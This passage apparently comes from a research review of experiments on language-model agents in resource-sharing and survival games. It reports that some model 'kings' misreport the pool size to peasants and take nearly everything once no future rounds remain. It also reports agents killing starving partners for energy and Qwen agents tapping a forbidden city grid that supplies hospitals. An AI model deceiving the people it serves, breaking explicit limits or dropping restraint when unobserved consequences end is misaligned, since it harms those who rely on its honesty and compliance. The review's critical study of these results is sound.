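A false figure can help preserve the resource. The o3 king that announced $80 then took nothing, explaining that a full pool would pay more over the remaining rounds. If peasants believe that the pool holds $80, an equal sustainable share looks like $10 instead of $15, so they have a reason to take less. A king can also use the same lie to take more for itself. In one GPT-4o run, the king announced $100, the peasants left $93, and the king took $60.

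Across the six models, adding the power to misreport shortened survival by only 0.7 rounds, which could easily be due to chance. However, survival had little room to get worse, because most groups collapsed even with an honest king. The power to misreport more reliably raised the king's share of the remaining pool, by about 9 percentage points, and made incomes less equal.

### Restraint that ends in the last round

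GPT-4o kings kept the pool going for twelve rounds in all five runs without misreporting, and o3 kings did so in two. In the surviving runs that Borah shows for these models, the kings took little in the early rounds and a large share only in round 12. Across its runs, the GPT-4o king took an average of about $20 per round through round 11 and about $75 in round 12.

Although the king showed restraint earlier, it did not treat the peasants as equals. It took more than $15 in about 63 percent of rounds. The pool could withstand this because the peasants typically took only $12 each, which left room for the king to take up to $24.

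Taking $12 per peasant as typical, the change from one round to the next looks like this:

| Round | King takes | Left in the pool | King's income | Each peasant's income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | $15 | $69 | $22.25 | $21.25 |
| 12 | $75 | $9 | $27.25 | $6.25 |

The king gains $5, and each peasant loses $15.

Borah compared the king's explanations in rounds 11 and 12. In round 11, the king wrote that a high pool would ensure the most regrowth for the final month. In round 12, it wrote that there was "no need to consider sustainability or regeneration". Every final-round explanation in these runs, from both kings and peasants, mentioned that there would be no future regrowth.

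The peasants' behaviour hardly matched their explanations. They took more than an equal share in only 0.6 percent of their decisions. A peasant maximising its income in the last round would have taken $30.

This is the closest the SovSim results come to showing what happens to restraint when dependence ends. Until round 11, the king's future income depends on regrowth and on the peasants still leaving most of the pool. After the king's last move, neither can affect it. The model, its power and its partners stayed the same within each run, so the king that took more was the same agent that had held back earlier.

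Agents without extra power also took more at the end, so power alone did not cause this change. When all agents had equal power, Llama-3.3-70B, Grok-4.1 and Gemini-3.1-Flash groups each earned a total of $920 in every run, and agents took more than an equal share in 8.3 percent of their decisions, or one in twelve. These figures fit groups in which everyone takes $15 for eleven rounds and $30 in the last, since 11 × $80 + $40 = $920. Borah also reports that no citizen took more than an equal share, which conflicts with the 8.3 percent.

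These groups emptied the pool in round 12 but still counted as survivors, because the reported survival rate includes any group that reaches that round. So equals did not sustain cooperation through the last round either. Power changed who bore the loss from the selfish ending. Four equals that each take $30 all earn $10, while in the example above the king earns $27.25 and each peasant earns $6.25.

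The timing suggests that the GPT-4o king's restraint was largely self-interested, since a king that cared only about its own total income would also wait until the last round. Borah's other evidence on motives is less informative. Two people labelled 360 samples of the models' reasoning as prosocial or individualistic, and 90 percent of those from GPT-4o kings in the ordinary king game counted as prosocial. But a selfish king with many rounds ahead also has good reason to write about sustainability. The king's choice helps to distinguish the two motives only when they would lead to different actions, as in round 12.

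The king also always knew how many rounds remained. Researchers could test how much its restraint depended on this by ending the game at random, without announcing a final round. They could also tell some groups in round 6 that the game is about to end, while parallel groups continue as planned. If only the kings that expect the end start taking everything, the cause is the loss of future benefits rather than gradual drift.

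### How people behave as bosses and kings

Borah adapted the games from *Bosses and Kings* (Cox, Ostrom and Walker, 2011), an experiment with 280 undergraduates in groups of four. Each group played one game for one round, with anonymous partners and for real money. The pool, limits and income formula were the same as in SovSim, but the pool did not regrow.

Groups with a king earned significantly less than groups of equals. Groups with a boss did not, but that comparison involved only eight groups with a boss and nine without, so it could have missed a moderate effect. Participants who moved before a king also took more than participants in equal groups. As with the o3 peasants, expecting a powerful player to move last may have been enough to weaken their restraint.

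Borah used the 19 human groups with a king as a benchmark, and reported that human kings took $18.16 and human peasants left $13.41 in the pool. By this comparison, GPT-4o's kings, who took $17.40 in the first round, behaved much like human kings. But $13.41 cannot be the amount left in the pool, because a king could not take $18.16 from it, and because three peasants can take at most $90 together, which leaves at least $30.

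The mistake comes from how Cox and colleagues report their results. They subtract each player's extraction from $30, the most that an ordinary player may take, so a figure of $13.41 means that each peasant took about $16.59. On the same scale, a king that "takes" $18.16 probably took $18.16 more than the $30 limit, or about $48.16 in total. A group with such a king would earn about $55, where the possible range is $40 to $120. This fits their conclusion that groups with a king came close to destroying all the available surplus. If kings had taken only $18.16, the group would have earned about $75.

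With this correction, the first-round comparison looks different:

| Players | Each peasant takes | King takes |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | $19.80 | $12.60 |
| GPT-4o | $12.00 | $17.40 |
| GPT-5 | $15.60 | $25.80 |
| o4-mini | $27.00 | $28.80 |
| People | $16.59 | about $48.16 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | $15.00 | $60.00 |
| GPT-4o-mini | $14.80 | $72.60 |

Human kings took nearly three times as much as GPT-4o kings, and Llama-3.3-70B came closest to the human kings. But the students played only once and had no later rounds to protect, whereas the models in the table had eleven more to come, so the gap doesn't show that GPT-4o is kinder than people. The last round of SovSim is a better match. In that round, the GPT-4o king took about $75 of the $84 that its peasants typically left, while the human kings took about $48 of $70.

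Cox and colleagues also ran a version in which participants began with their own money and chose how much to contribute to a shared fund. The possible payoffs were the same, but on average kings took a net $0.63 from the shared fund, whereas kings in the common-pool game took $18.16 more than the ordinary limit. Cox and colleagues explain this by reciprocity. A king can see it as generous when peasants contribute their own money, but even a moderate amount taken from a common pool reduces what the king could have had. SovSim uses only the common pool, so its results may exaggerate how much language-model kings would take when others have clearly given something up.

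### When a policy creates the inequality

Unequal treatment can also come from a policy instead of a dominant agent. In *Investigating Prosocial Behavior Theory in LLM Agents under Policy-Induced Inequities*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied this case with agents that have no power over each other.

Zhou and colleagues created 104 agents, each with a prompt that described its age, income, education and personality traits such as empathy. The agents read about six everyday situations, including donating, volunteering and recycling, and rated their willingness to help on a seven-point scale. The researchers then introduced one of two inequalities. With unequal rewards, only some of the agents who did the same good deed received recognition. With unequal burdens, the same task was harder for some agents than for others, as when a rich and a poor person each have to donate $100.

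GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 agents became less willing to help. Their ratings fell by 25 to 32 percent with unequal rewards and 19 to 23 percent with unequal burdens. GPT-4o agents started from an average of about 4.1, so a 25 percent fall would bring them to about 3.1.

Zhou and colleagues also placed GPT-4o agents in a social network and gave 20 percent of them an unfair burden. In each of 30 rounds, a tenth of the network's links became active, and agents could see the latest choices of their neighbours on those links. By round 10, most agents reported a stronger sense of unfairness, including many that had not been treated unfairly themselves. Agents across the network also became less willing to help over the same period.

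The before-and-after comparison is useful because it measures agents' willingness to help before the inequality begins. But the agents only stated their intentions, with no shared resource to preserve and nothing to give up by choosing a high number. Asking them in every round how unfairly they felt treated may also have drawn their attention to unfairness. A network that answered the same questions without any unequal treatment would show how much of the decline came from the questions and from agents copying each other.

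The decline also has a different cause than in SovSim, where peasants had a strategic reason to take more because a king could take whatever they left. In the policy study, being helpful did not expose an agent to exploitation, so the lower ratings more likely come from the models associating unfair treatment with unwillingness to help.

In a separate test, Zhou and colleagues let agents punish unfairness. One player divided $30 with another, and the agent could either accept the division and receive $10, or give up part of that $10 to wipe out the first player's earnings. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o reliably punished unfair divisions, and more often than human participants did when the division was very unequal. SovSim's peasants could respond to a greedy king only by taking more themselves, which also harmed the other peasants. Letting the peasants pay to fine the king would show whether they do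 that instead of emptying the pool, and whether the threat makes the king take less even in the last round.

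## What do language-model agents do when their survival depends on scarce resources?

An agent in SovSim loses income when the pool collapses, but it stays in the game. In Rehm's fishery and other simulations, an agent that runs out of food or energy drops out. Results from these harsher games conflict. Under scarcity, some agents killed each other, some gave away their last energy, some traded more, and some hardly changed. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in the rules, which determine whether an agent gains by attacking and whether it needs help to survive.

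### Five kinds of scarcity

In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, Masumori and Ikegami (2025) placed agents on a grid modelled on Sugarscape, a classic simulation of agents that gather food. Every step uses energy, and an agent that runs out dies. Agents can give each other energy, or kill another agent and take its energy. In the harshest test, two agents start side by side with 20 units of energy each and no food on the grid.

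In *Survival at Any Cost?*, Mohammadi and Yavari (2025) gave four agents a shared battery. Each agent lost one unit of power per turn for 13 turns. It could draw from the battery, transfer power to another agent, or take 10 units from a city grid. The prompt forbade using the grid because it supplied hospitals and homes.

In *The Yerkes-Dodson Curve for AI Agents*, Pasichnyk (2026) let 16 agents gather food, trade and fight, and varied how much food each agent used per turn, called its upkeep. In *The Energy Society*, agents lose energy whenever they generate text and gain it by answering exam questions, called jobs. An agent that runs out of energy can return only if another agent donates some.

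The oldest of the five experiments, *Can LLM-Augmented autonomous agents cooperate?* (Mosquera, Pinzón and colleagues, 2024), put three agents in Melting Pot's open commons game with a single apple tree. These agents cannot starve, but the game ends when the apples run out.

| Simulation | Scarce condition | Comparison | Models | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starving pair | Two agents, no food | Up to 60 agents with food | Eight, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku | Probably six per model |
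| Shared battery | 10 units per agent, 10 in the battery | 15 and 15, or 30 and 30 | Eleven, including Qwen 2.5 72B | Ten per model and condition |
| Trading and fighting | Upkeep of 4 to 7 | Upkeep of 2 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | One per level, two at upkeep 2 |
| Jobs for energy | 6 jobs per round | 12 jobs per round | Five small models | Five per condition |
| Apple trees | One tree | Six trees | GPT-3.5, with GPT-4 choosing actions | Ten per condition |

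### Does attacking pay?

Starving pairs of agents behaved quite differently depending on which model ran them. Masumori and Ikegami recorded how often the agents attacked or shared, first with the ordinary prompt and then with one extra sentence telling them they were players in a simulation game.

| Model | Attacked | Shared | Attacked ("game") | Shared ("game") |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83% | 0% | 17% | 17% |
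| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50% | 0% | 50% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0% | 83% | 0% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0% | 17% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0% | 0% | 0% | 50% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0% | 0% | 0% | 17% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The number of trials is not reported, but every percentage is a multiple of one sixth, which suggests six trials per model and prompt.

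An agent can live longer in this test by attacking. An agent that stays still uses one unit of energy per step, so 20 units last about 20 steps, while an agent that kills its neighbour can last about 40. But peace doesn't increase the pair's combined lifespan, which is about 40 steps either way. The test therefore fails one of the conditions for a social dilemma, that mutual cooperation must yield a higher total than one agent exploiting the other (2R > T + S).

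Sharing does not increase the pair's total survival time, because each unit given lengthens the recipient's life by one step and shortens the giver's by one. Claude 3.5 Haiku's generosity therefore could not help the pair survive longer, though the agents could not know this for certain, since each saw only a small area around itself. In many trials, they searched for food together until both died.

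When food was available, in longer runs with up to 60 agents, GPT-4o agents shared often and attacked only occasionally. Scarcity may explain why agents behaved differently in the two conditions, but the longer runs also had more agents and allowed them to reproduce. No pair experienced both conditions, so the attacks under scarcity do not show that agents gave up an earlier habit of sharing.

In Masumori and Ikegami's results, GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 never attacked, while Gemini 2.5 Flash attacked as often as the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro. This gives little support to their conclusion that larger models are more aggressive.

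They also suggest that GPT-4o has a genuine survival instinct, because it attacked less when told that it was playing a game. But adding that sentence to the prompt changed nothing about energy or death, so the drop could equally mean that GPT-4o responds to how the prompt describes the situation. The evidence is also weak, since attacks fell from five in six trials to one in six, and chance alone would produce a difference this large about 8 percent of the time.

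Agents sometimes attack even when they gain nothing directly. In Pasichnyk's arena, an attack injures the victim and uses up one of the attacker's tokens, a second resource that agents use for trading. The attacker gets none of the victim's food and at best ends up with fewer rivals. The agents still made 76 and 85 attacks in the two runs at upkeep 2.

The agents made only 39 attacks at upkeep 6 and 19 at upkeep 7 because higher upkeep killed them sooner, leaving fewer to act. They had not become more peaceful, since attacks made up 11.7 percent of all actions in one of the runs at upkeep 2 and 12.7 percent at upkeep 6.

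Payoffs therefore explain only part of the fighting. Claude 3.5 Sonnet attacked regularly in this arena, while two other Claude models in the starving-pair test never attacked a starving neighbour, though they could have taken its energy. The two tests differ both in the models used and in the consequences of an attack, which kills at once in the starving-pair test.

In another run at upkeep 2, Pasichnyk let agents reproduce if a partner agreed, and no agent attacked. Pasichnyk attributes this to competition for mates, but the run also had a smaller grid, new actions and fewer turns, so the cause is unclear.

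Agents in *The Energy Society* had less reason to harm each other. An agent could use 10 energy to sabotage a job, making it worthless to everyone, but it then could not attempt a job itself that round. Only one of the five models did this, four times, and only when instructed to maximise its own energy. The experiment allowed sabotage only with the full 12 jobs per round, so it does not show whether scarcity would have made sabotage more common.

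### What happens when a shared store runs out

In the battery experiment, Mohammadi and Yavari's logs for Qwen 2.5 72B show the same agents before and after they emptied the battery within a run.

In one run, four agents started with 30 units of power each and took small, fair amounts from a battery that held another 30. On turn 4, with 22 units left in the battery, one agent wrote that they should avoid emptying it too quickly. By turn 7 it was empty, and all four moved to the access point for the city grid in the same turn. None of them needed more power, since even an agent that had drawn nothing would still have had about 24 units for the seven remaining turns.

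With 10 units per agent and 10 in the battery, the change came earlier. The agents shared out the battery fairly within two turns, decided on turn 4 to use the city grid, and were all taking power from it by turn 5.

There was no comparison run in which the battery stayed full, but the timing of the change is some evidence against gradual drift. If the agents had become less careful as the game went on, they would probably have changed at a similar turn in both runs. Instead, they changed soon after the battery ran out. These are two selected logs, so they do not show how many of the other runs followed the same course.

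Across ten runs per condition, Qwen agents used the city grid an average of 19.7 times with the largest supply and 31.3 times with the smallest. Mohammadi and Yavari interpret the increase as moral decline under scarcity. The timing of the two logs suggests a simpler explanation:

| Starting supply | First turn of grid use | Most uses possible | Average uses | Share of chances used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
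| 30 per agent, 30 in the battery | 8 | 24 | 19.7 | 82% |
| 10 per agent, 10 in the battery | 5 | 36 | 31.3 | 87% |

If the other runs had similar timing, scarcity mainly gave the agents more turns in which to use the city grid. Once they had started using it, they did so almost as freely when they had plenty of power as when they were short of it.

The agents took far more than they needed to survive. Mohammadi and Yavari calculate that a group needs 50 units for the whole game, but 31.3 uses of the city grid bring in 313 units. In another condition, agents received a message after each use that they felt guilty. Qwen agents with the smallest supply used the city grid only 6.9 times on average in that condition, and all of them survived.

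Other models reacted differently to the empty battery. When supplies were plentiful, three of four DeepSeek agents first tried to negotiate. A Gemini 2.0 Flash agent set off for the city grid with 29 units on turn 1, before the battery ran out. Claude 3.5 Haiku agents almost never used the city grid, and only 45 percent of them survived with the smallest supply.

Mohammadi and Yavari argue that all four agents could have survived by cooperating. They put each agent's need at 12.5 units. Each agent starts with 10, so each would have to draw exactly 2.5 from the battery. If one agent draws 3, too little is left for the others.

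Even an equal split of the 50 units may not have kept all four agents running. Each would have started with 12.5 units and had 0.5 left after 12 turns. One Claude agent reached the final turn with 0.5 units and still shut down. If each agent needs 13 units, the group needs 52, so at least one agent would have to use the city grid or shut down, however well they cooperated.

The battery is a common-pool resource, whereas the city grid never runs out. An agent that uses the grid harms people outside the group but takes nothing from its partners. The change in Qwen's behaviour is therefore better evidence that agents dropped a moral rule than that they stopped cooperating. Refilling the battery midway through a run would show whether the agents return to fair sharing or keep using the grid.

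The single apple tree in Mosquera and colleagues' experiment can keep producing apples if the agents are careful. As in the commons game of Perolat and colleagues, apples grow back only if other apples remain nearby. The agents learned this from the prompt but could not discuss it. Some groups were told to be cooperative, some to be selfish, and some neither.

None of the three kinds of group harvested sustainably. Agents told to cooperate ate more slowly and kept the tree alive slightly longer, but did not collect many more apples.

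Selfishness does not seem to be the main reason agents exhaust shared resources. In the version with six trees, agents approached the last apple of a tree about equally often whatever their instructions, which suggests that they did not understand the consequences of taking it. The harvest can survive such a mistake when there are six trees, but not when there is only one. These results come from models of 2023 and 2024, and several newer models have preserved the fishery in GovSim.

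### Does moderate pressure increase cooperation?

Pasichnyk reports that agents cooperate most under moderate pressure and compares this to the Yerkes-Dodson law, a psychological theory that performance is best at a medium level of stress. The evidence is the number of completed trades:

| Upkeep | Completed trades | Attacks | Survivors (of 16) | Turns played | Total actions | Trades per 100 actions |
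|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 11 | 76 | 3 | 60 | 648 | 1.7 |
| 2 (second run) | 12 | 85 | 4 | 60 | about 740 | 1.6 |
| 4 | 12 | 63 | 2 | 60 | 537 | 2.2 |
| 5 | 29 | 61 | 2 | 60 | 419 | 6.9 |
| 6 | 16 | 39 | 1 | 58 | 308 | 5.2 |
| 7 | 8 | 19 | 1 | 20 | 201 | 4.0 |

A peak at moderate scarcity is plausible. Mazzolini and Celani's model also favours sharing only when food is neither too scarce nor too plentiful.

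But the peak in this experiment depends heavily on a single run. Upkeep 4 produced no more trades than upkeep 2, and a configuration error left upkeep 3 untested. Every run in the table used the same random seed, which fixes the simulation's random choices.

The project's other runs suggest that the number of trades varies more by chance than Pasichnyk infers from the similar results of the two runs at upkeep 2. Three earlier runs, also at upkeep 2 and with as many places to find food and tokens, produced 37, 4 and 0 trades. The 37 is higher than the supposed peak of 29. These runs are not exact repeats because they used an earlier version of the simulation, but the runs with 37 and 4 trades used the same version and seed as each other.

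Part of the decline in trades at high upkeep also occurs because groups that are dying out take fewer actions. At upkeep 7, the agents completed fewer trades in total than at upkeep 2, but more than twice as many per 100 actions. They also spent a larger share of their actions proposing trades than at any other upkeep level.

Under the severe pressure of upkeep 7, agents still tried to trade, but their proposals succeeded less often. They proposed about 19 trades and completed 8, compared with about 35 proposals and 29 completed trades at upkeep 5.

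"Low pressure" is also a misleading name for upkeep 2. The grid produces 24 units of food per turn, and 16 agents at upkeep 2 need 32. Trading cannot close this gap, because it only moves food between agents. Twelve or thirteen of the 16 agents died in these runs, so the experiment compares different degrees of severe scarcity.

Pasichnyk also writes that social behaviour disappeared under extreme pressure, at upkeep 8 to 15, but the full results show that it only became rare. Agents completed two trades at upkeep 8, one at 9 and one at 15, and they attacked each other in every run. These games lasted ten turns or fewer, which left agents little time to interact. The games also had only one or two places to find food instead of eight, so higher upkeep was not the only change.

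Trades are an uncertain measure of cooperation because both sides must agree to them and both can gain, so an agent doesn't have to give up anything for the group. A hungry agent with spare tokens has a selfish reason to trade. The starving pairs had only energy to exchange, so one agent could help the other only by giving energy away. Scarcity could therefore have opposite effects on measured cooperation in the two experiments, even with the same model.

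Repeating each upkeep level with many seeds would show whether the peak is real. Counting proposals per living agent would separate agents' willingness to trade from the effect of deaths.

### Who needs help to survive?

*The Energy Society* tested a milder kind of scarcity by halving the number of jobs. Some agents had instructions to maximise their own energy, and others to maximise the group's total energy. The table shows the average number of rounds, out of 30, that each model remained active. Sizes are in billions of parameters, the adjustable numbers in a model.

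| Model | Own energy, 12 jobs | Own energy, 6 jobs | Group energy, 12 jobs | Group energy, 6 jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma4-E4B (4) | 30.0 | 30.0 | 23.8 | 23.8 |
| Nemotron-3-Nano-4B (4) | 30.0 | 30.0 | 30.0 | 30.0 |
| Qwen3.5-4B (4) | 30.0 | 30.0 | 28.8 | 30.0 |
| Qwen3-8B (8) | 14.0 | 9.2 | 19.2 | 14.0 |
| Qwen3.5-9B (9) | 5.2 | 7.2 | 10.4 | 9.8 |

The three small models did about as well with half the jobs as with all of them. Qwen3-8B lasted about five fewer rounds under both sets of instructions, but its results varied widely between runs. The largest model lasted slightly longer with fewer jobs when it worked for itself, so scarcity did not consistently hurt the larger models.

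The larger models were already struggling with 12 jobs because they used more energy. For each word fragment a model generates, the simulation deducts energy in proportion to the square root of the model's size, so Qwen3.5-9B uses 1.5 times as much per fragment as a 4-billion-parameter model. It also generated about 10,000 fragments per round, compared with about 4,200 for Gemma. As a result, it used about 3.5 times as much energy per round as Gemma.

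Six jobs may also have been enough for the small models, because there were only five agents and each could still have a job to itself. Competition eased further once the larger models ran out of energy. Fewer jobs also gave the agents less to think about, so they used less energy deciding. Competition did increase somewhat. When agents worked for themselves, two or more chose the same job 17.2 times per run, up from 12.8, and had to split any reward.

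The instructions affected how often agents helped much more than scarcity did. Agents told to maximise their own energy never donated, whether there were 12 jobs or 6. With the group goal, donations made up 29 percent of Gemma's actions with 12 jobs and 24 percent with 6, while Qwen3.5-4B's share rose from 9 percent with 12 jobs to 13 percent with 6.

With 12 jobs, most donations went to the two larger models, which needed them to stay active. When generating text used energy at the same rate for every model, none ran out and none donated. But the donors did not depend on the recipients. With the group goal and 12 jobs, Qwen3-8B earned back only 45 percent of the energy it used, and Qwen3.5-9B 36 percent.

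Keeping these models active therefore reduced the group's total energy, which the donors had been told to maximise. The donors intended to cooperate, but the group would probably have ended up with more energy if it had let its largest members stay inactive.

Mosquera and colleagues found a similar gap between intention and result in the game with six trees, where agents told to cooperate attacked least but collected the fewest apples. They appeared to equate cooperation with not attacking, even though attacking was their only way to stop another agent from overharvesting. Agents not assigned a personality could attack more selectively. When told in the prompt that an agent called Pedro was selfish, they aimed 86 percent of their attacks at him.

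Mohammadi and Yavari count only power transfers as cooperation and report almost none. With the smallest supply, no model averaged more than 1.6 transfers per run. But agents that divide the battery fairly have little need for transfers. Transfers also take time, because both agents must be at the same table and every move uses a turn.

By this measure, the Qwen agents never cooperated, even while they shared the battery fairly. GovSim instead defines cooperation as holding back from a shared resource, and by that definition the agents cooperated until the battery was empty.

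## How far do these results carry over to other agents and settings?

Most of the language-model experiments used small groups, usually copies of one model, with one wording of the rules and about five runs per condition. Changing any of these can change how much the agents cooperate. Results for reinforcement learners have similar limits, since many prosocial groups in Melting Pot lost most of their advantage when they played with unfamiliar agents. Most of the evidence comes from language models because prompts are easier to vary than trained policies.

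### Does a more capable model cooperate more?

In GovSim, newer models and models trained to reason step by step tended to preserve the shared resource better. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) found nearly the opposite in a public goods game, where agents contribute to a shared fund instead of taking from one.

Seven copies of a model play for 15 rounds. In each round, every agent receives 20 tokens and decides how many to contribute to a shared fund. The experimenters multiply the fund by 1.6 and divide it equally among the group. If all seven agents are in the same group, each contributed token returns 1.6/7, or about 0.23 tokens, to the agent that gave it. A selfish agent therefore gives nothing, although everyone would earn more if all gave everything. Agents can also join a group whose members may pay to reward or punish each other.

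| Model | Trained for reasoning | Average contribution (of 20) | Share contributing 5 or less |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | No | 18.7 | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | No | 14.9 | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | No | 14.3 | 0% |
| GPT-4o | No | 13.7 | 0% |
| o3-mini, high effort | Yes | 12.6 | 30% |
| o3-mini, medium effort | Yes | 11.1 | 0% |
| o3-mini, low effort | Yes | 9.3 | 7% |
| o1-preview | Yes | 9.2 | 51% |
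| o1-mini | Yes | 5.4 | 69% |

The reasoning models contributed less, but o3-mini contributed more at higher reasoning effort, so more reasoning does not always mean less cooperation. The figures for high-effort o3-mini and o1-preview each come from a single run. The models also differ in ways other than reasoning.

Changing how one model reasons is a cleaner test. In *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, Li and Shirado (2025) prompted GPT-4o to reason before it chose in a public goods game, and compared other models with and without reasoning. They conclude that reasoning can trap a model in individually rational choices. In *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, Bin Tareaf (2026) ran twelve open-weight models through five standard experiments. Asking one of them, Qwen3-8B, to reason step by step lowered its cooperation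 by 99 percentage points.

Newer models defect even without explicit reasoning. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested six models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, in four dilemmas, each played only once. All the newer models defected nearly every time, including a version of Gemini that answered without reasoning. GPT-4o, the oldest, cooperated about half the time in three of the games. However, the prompt told every agent to maximise its own points, so the result shows that these models can find the selfish choice, but not that they would make it if the prompt left the goal open.

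The payoffs probably explain why capability helps cooperation in GovSim and harms it in public goods games. A selfish agent that understands GovSim has reason to leave fish in the lake, because it will catch some of their offspring. In a public goods game played once, the same agent calculates that contributing loses it money.

*Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (2026) reports that stronger models can also worsen the group's outcome when agents compete for a limited resource. One possible reason is that agents with similar training make similar choices, and so crowd the resource at the same time.

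*The Curse of Rationality in Dynamic Public Goods Games*, an ICLR 2026 study, tested agents on a project that returns nothing until the group has invested enough. Agents running on Qwen2.5-7B, which the study treats as the stronger reasoner, tended to free-ride, and their project stalled, while Llama3-8B agents reached the profitable stage. Promises of exact amounts raised cooperation much more than vague appeals.

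Incentives from outside the group could fail early in this game, when resources were scarce, so an incentive that works in a productive commons may not work in a depleted one. But scarcity in this game means that a project has not yet produced a return, which differs from a shrinking stock of fish. Two small models are also too few to show that better reasoning caused the free-riding.

### Rules that restored cooperation

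Tewolde and colleagues also added rules that give selfish agents a reason to cooperate. In the table, 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 1 is the payoff when everyone cooperates. The last column shows results from a simulated population in which models with higher payoffs become more common.

| Added rule | Mixed group of models | After better-paid models spread |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
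| New partner each round, with its record and its past partners' records | 0.23 | – |
| New partner each round, with its own record only | 0.32 | – |
| Repeated play with the same partner | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| A mediator that can act for the agents | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contracts with payments between agents | 0.80 | 1.00 |

The repeated Prisoner's Dilemma (R = 2, P = 1, S = 0, T = 3) continues after each round with a probability of 80 percent, so a game lasts five rounds on average. Two agents that always cooperate can expect 10 points each. An agent that always defects, against a partner that cooperates in the first round and never again, can expect only 7 points, with 3 from the first round and an average of 4 from the later rounds.

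Contracts work even in a single round. If anyone who defects must give the other player 2 points, cooperating earns 2 points and defecting earns 1, whatever the other player does. The agents proposed and voted on the contracts themselves, and one well-designed proposal was often enough.

Records of past behaviour helped much less, although reputation can also sustain cooperation in theory. Agents cooperated less with a partner that had cooperated in its last round than with one that had no record yet.

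None of these games gave one agent lasting control over the others. A king in SovSim might reject a contract that limits its harvest, so contracts may not score as high in groups with a dominant member.

### Rewording the same game

In *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations*, Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) had two copies of a model play ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma, with 30 runs per condition. They kept the agents' persona, a short description of character and strategy, the same but varied its format. GPT-5.2 agents cooperated in 98.2 percent of decisions with the plain format and in 23.0 percent with a more descriptive one.

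They also presented the game in neutral, moral or risk-related terms, and showed the history of play as a table or a story. The next table gives the largest difference in cooperation, in percentage points, that each kind of change made. Asterisks mark differences that were not statistically significant.

| Model | Persona format | Framing of the game | Format of the history |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 75.2 | 19.3 | 6.2 |
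| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 77.7 | 3.3 | 2.7* |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 36.0 | 9.0* | 13.8* |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 7.7 | 8.8 | 1.0* |

A longer description can add meaning the researchers did not intend, so some of the persona effect may be a response to content. That explanation does not apply to one of Bin Tareaf's tests, which only swapped the order in which the prompt lists the two actions. Qwen3-14B's cooperation rate then fell by 58 percentage points, and Llama-3.1's fell by 40.

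Such large effects of presentation were unusual. Across Bin Tareaf's experiments, presenting the same information differently significantly changed behaviour in 8 of 71 comparisons. Changing what the agents were told or how they had to answer, such as by giving them a selfish persona or telling them to reason step by step, did so in 56 of 111.

Cooperation also depends on the story around the game. *Same Game, Different Story* (2026) estimates that a story about sharing with friends raises cooperation by about 31 percentage points compared with a business story with the same payoffs. The figure is rough because the analysis reconstructs published cooperation rates and includes no new runs.

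Some results hold when the game is reworded. When Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues retold their game as a narrative, Llama-3.3-70B still mostly cooperated and o1-mini still mostly defected. Borah's neutral role names also made little difference in SovSim. However, both checks used models that tended strongly in one direction.

The direction of an effect may also carry over better than the level of cooperation. In *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (2025), three models played a public goods game in English and Vietnamese. Cooperation collapsed faster in Vietnamese, but in both languages it was generally higher when the multiplier on contributions was larger. A scarcity or power experiment would be more convincing if the same effect appeared under several wordings.

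### Multiplying the payoffs

Multiplying every payoff in a Prisoner's Dilemma by the same positive number leaves the dilemma unchanged. Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, used this to test whether agents respond to the incentives or to the size of the numbers. Five models each played the game against copies of themselves at ten scales, with penalties from 0.01 to 1,000 times the original.

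| Model | Lowest cooperation rate | Highest cooperation rate |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.20 | 27% | 91% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 44% | 68% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68% | 87% |
| Qwen3 235B | 40% | 49% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 37% | 45% |

For every model, the difference between the lowest and highest of the ten rates was larger than chance would plausibly produce. The models' rates often moved in opposite directions, so an average across models hides much of the change.

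The largest changes occurred near the small end of the scale, where penalties were fractions. This may be why *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) found no qualitative effect when it multiplied payoffs by 3 and by 10.

Scarcity experiments often give agents smaller numbers as well as a harder problem. If the fish stock in a lake falls from 100 tons to 1, agents may behave differently partly because the number is smaller. Researchers could check this by giving the smaller stock as 1,000 kilograms, which changes the number but not the amount of fish.

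Instructions can also have the opposite of their intended effect. At the two smallest scales, all five of Han and colleagues' models cooperated more when the prompt called them selfish than when it called them cooperative. Qwen3 and Grok did so at every scale. The prompt describes a criminal interrogation, so "cooperative" may have suggested helping the interrogators, but the experiment does not establish the cause. Researchers who compare selfish and altruistic groups need to check that the instructions work as intended in their game.

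### Familiar games and recognised tests

A language model has probably been trained on many accounts of the Prisoner's Dilemma, so it may repeat the moves they describe without working out the payoffs it is given. The models Tewolde and colleagues tested did best in this game, and the researchers suspect that its simplicity or its frequency in training data may be the reason. *Equilibrium Residuals Expose Three Regimes of Matrix-Game Strategic Reasoning in Language Models* (2026) describes models that solve textbook games perfectly but do much worse on newly generated payoff tables.

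Bin Tareaf changed the payoffs of well-known games to separate memory from calculation. In the ultimatum game, one player offers another a share of 100 points. If the second player rejects the offer, both normally get nothing, yet people often reject offers below about a third of the total. In the changed version, the second player gets 40 points for rejecting an offer, and so does better by rejecting any offer below 40.

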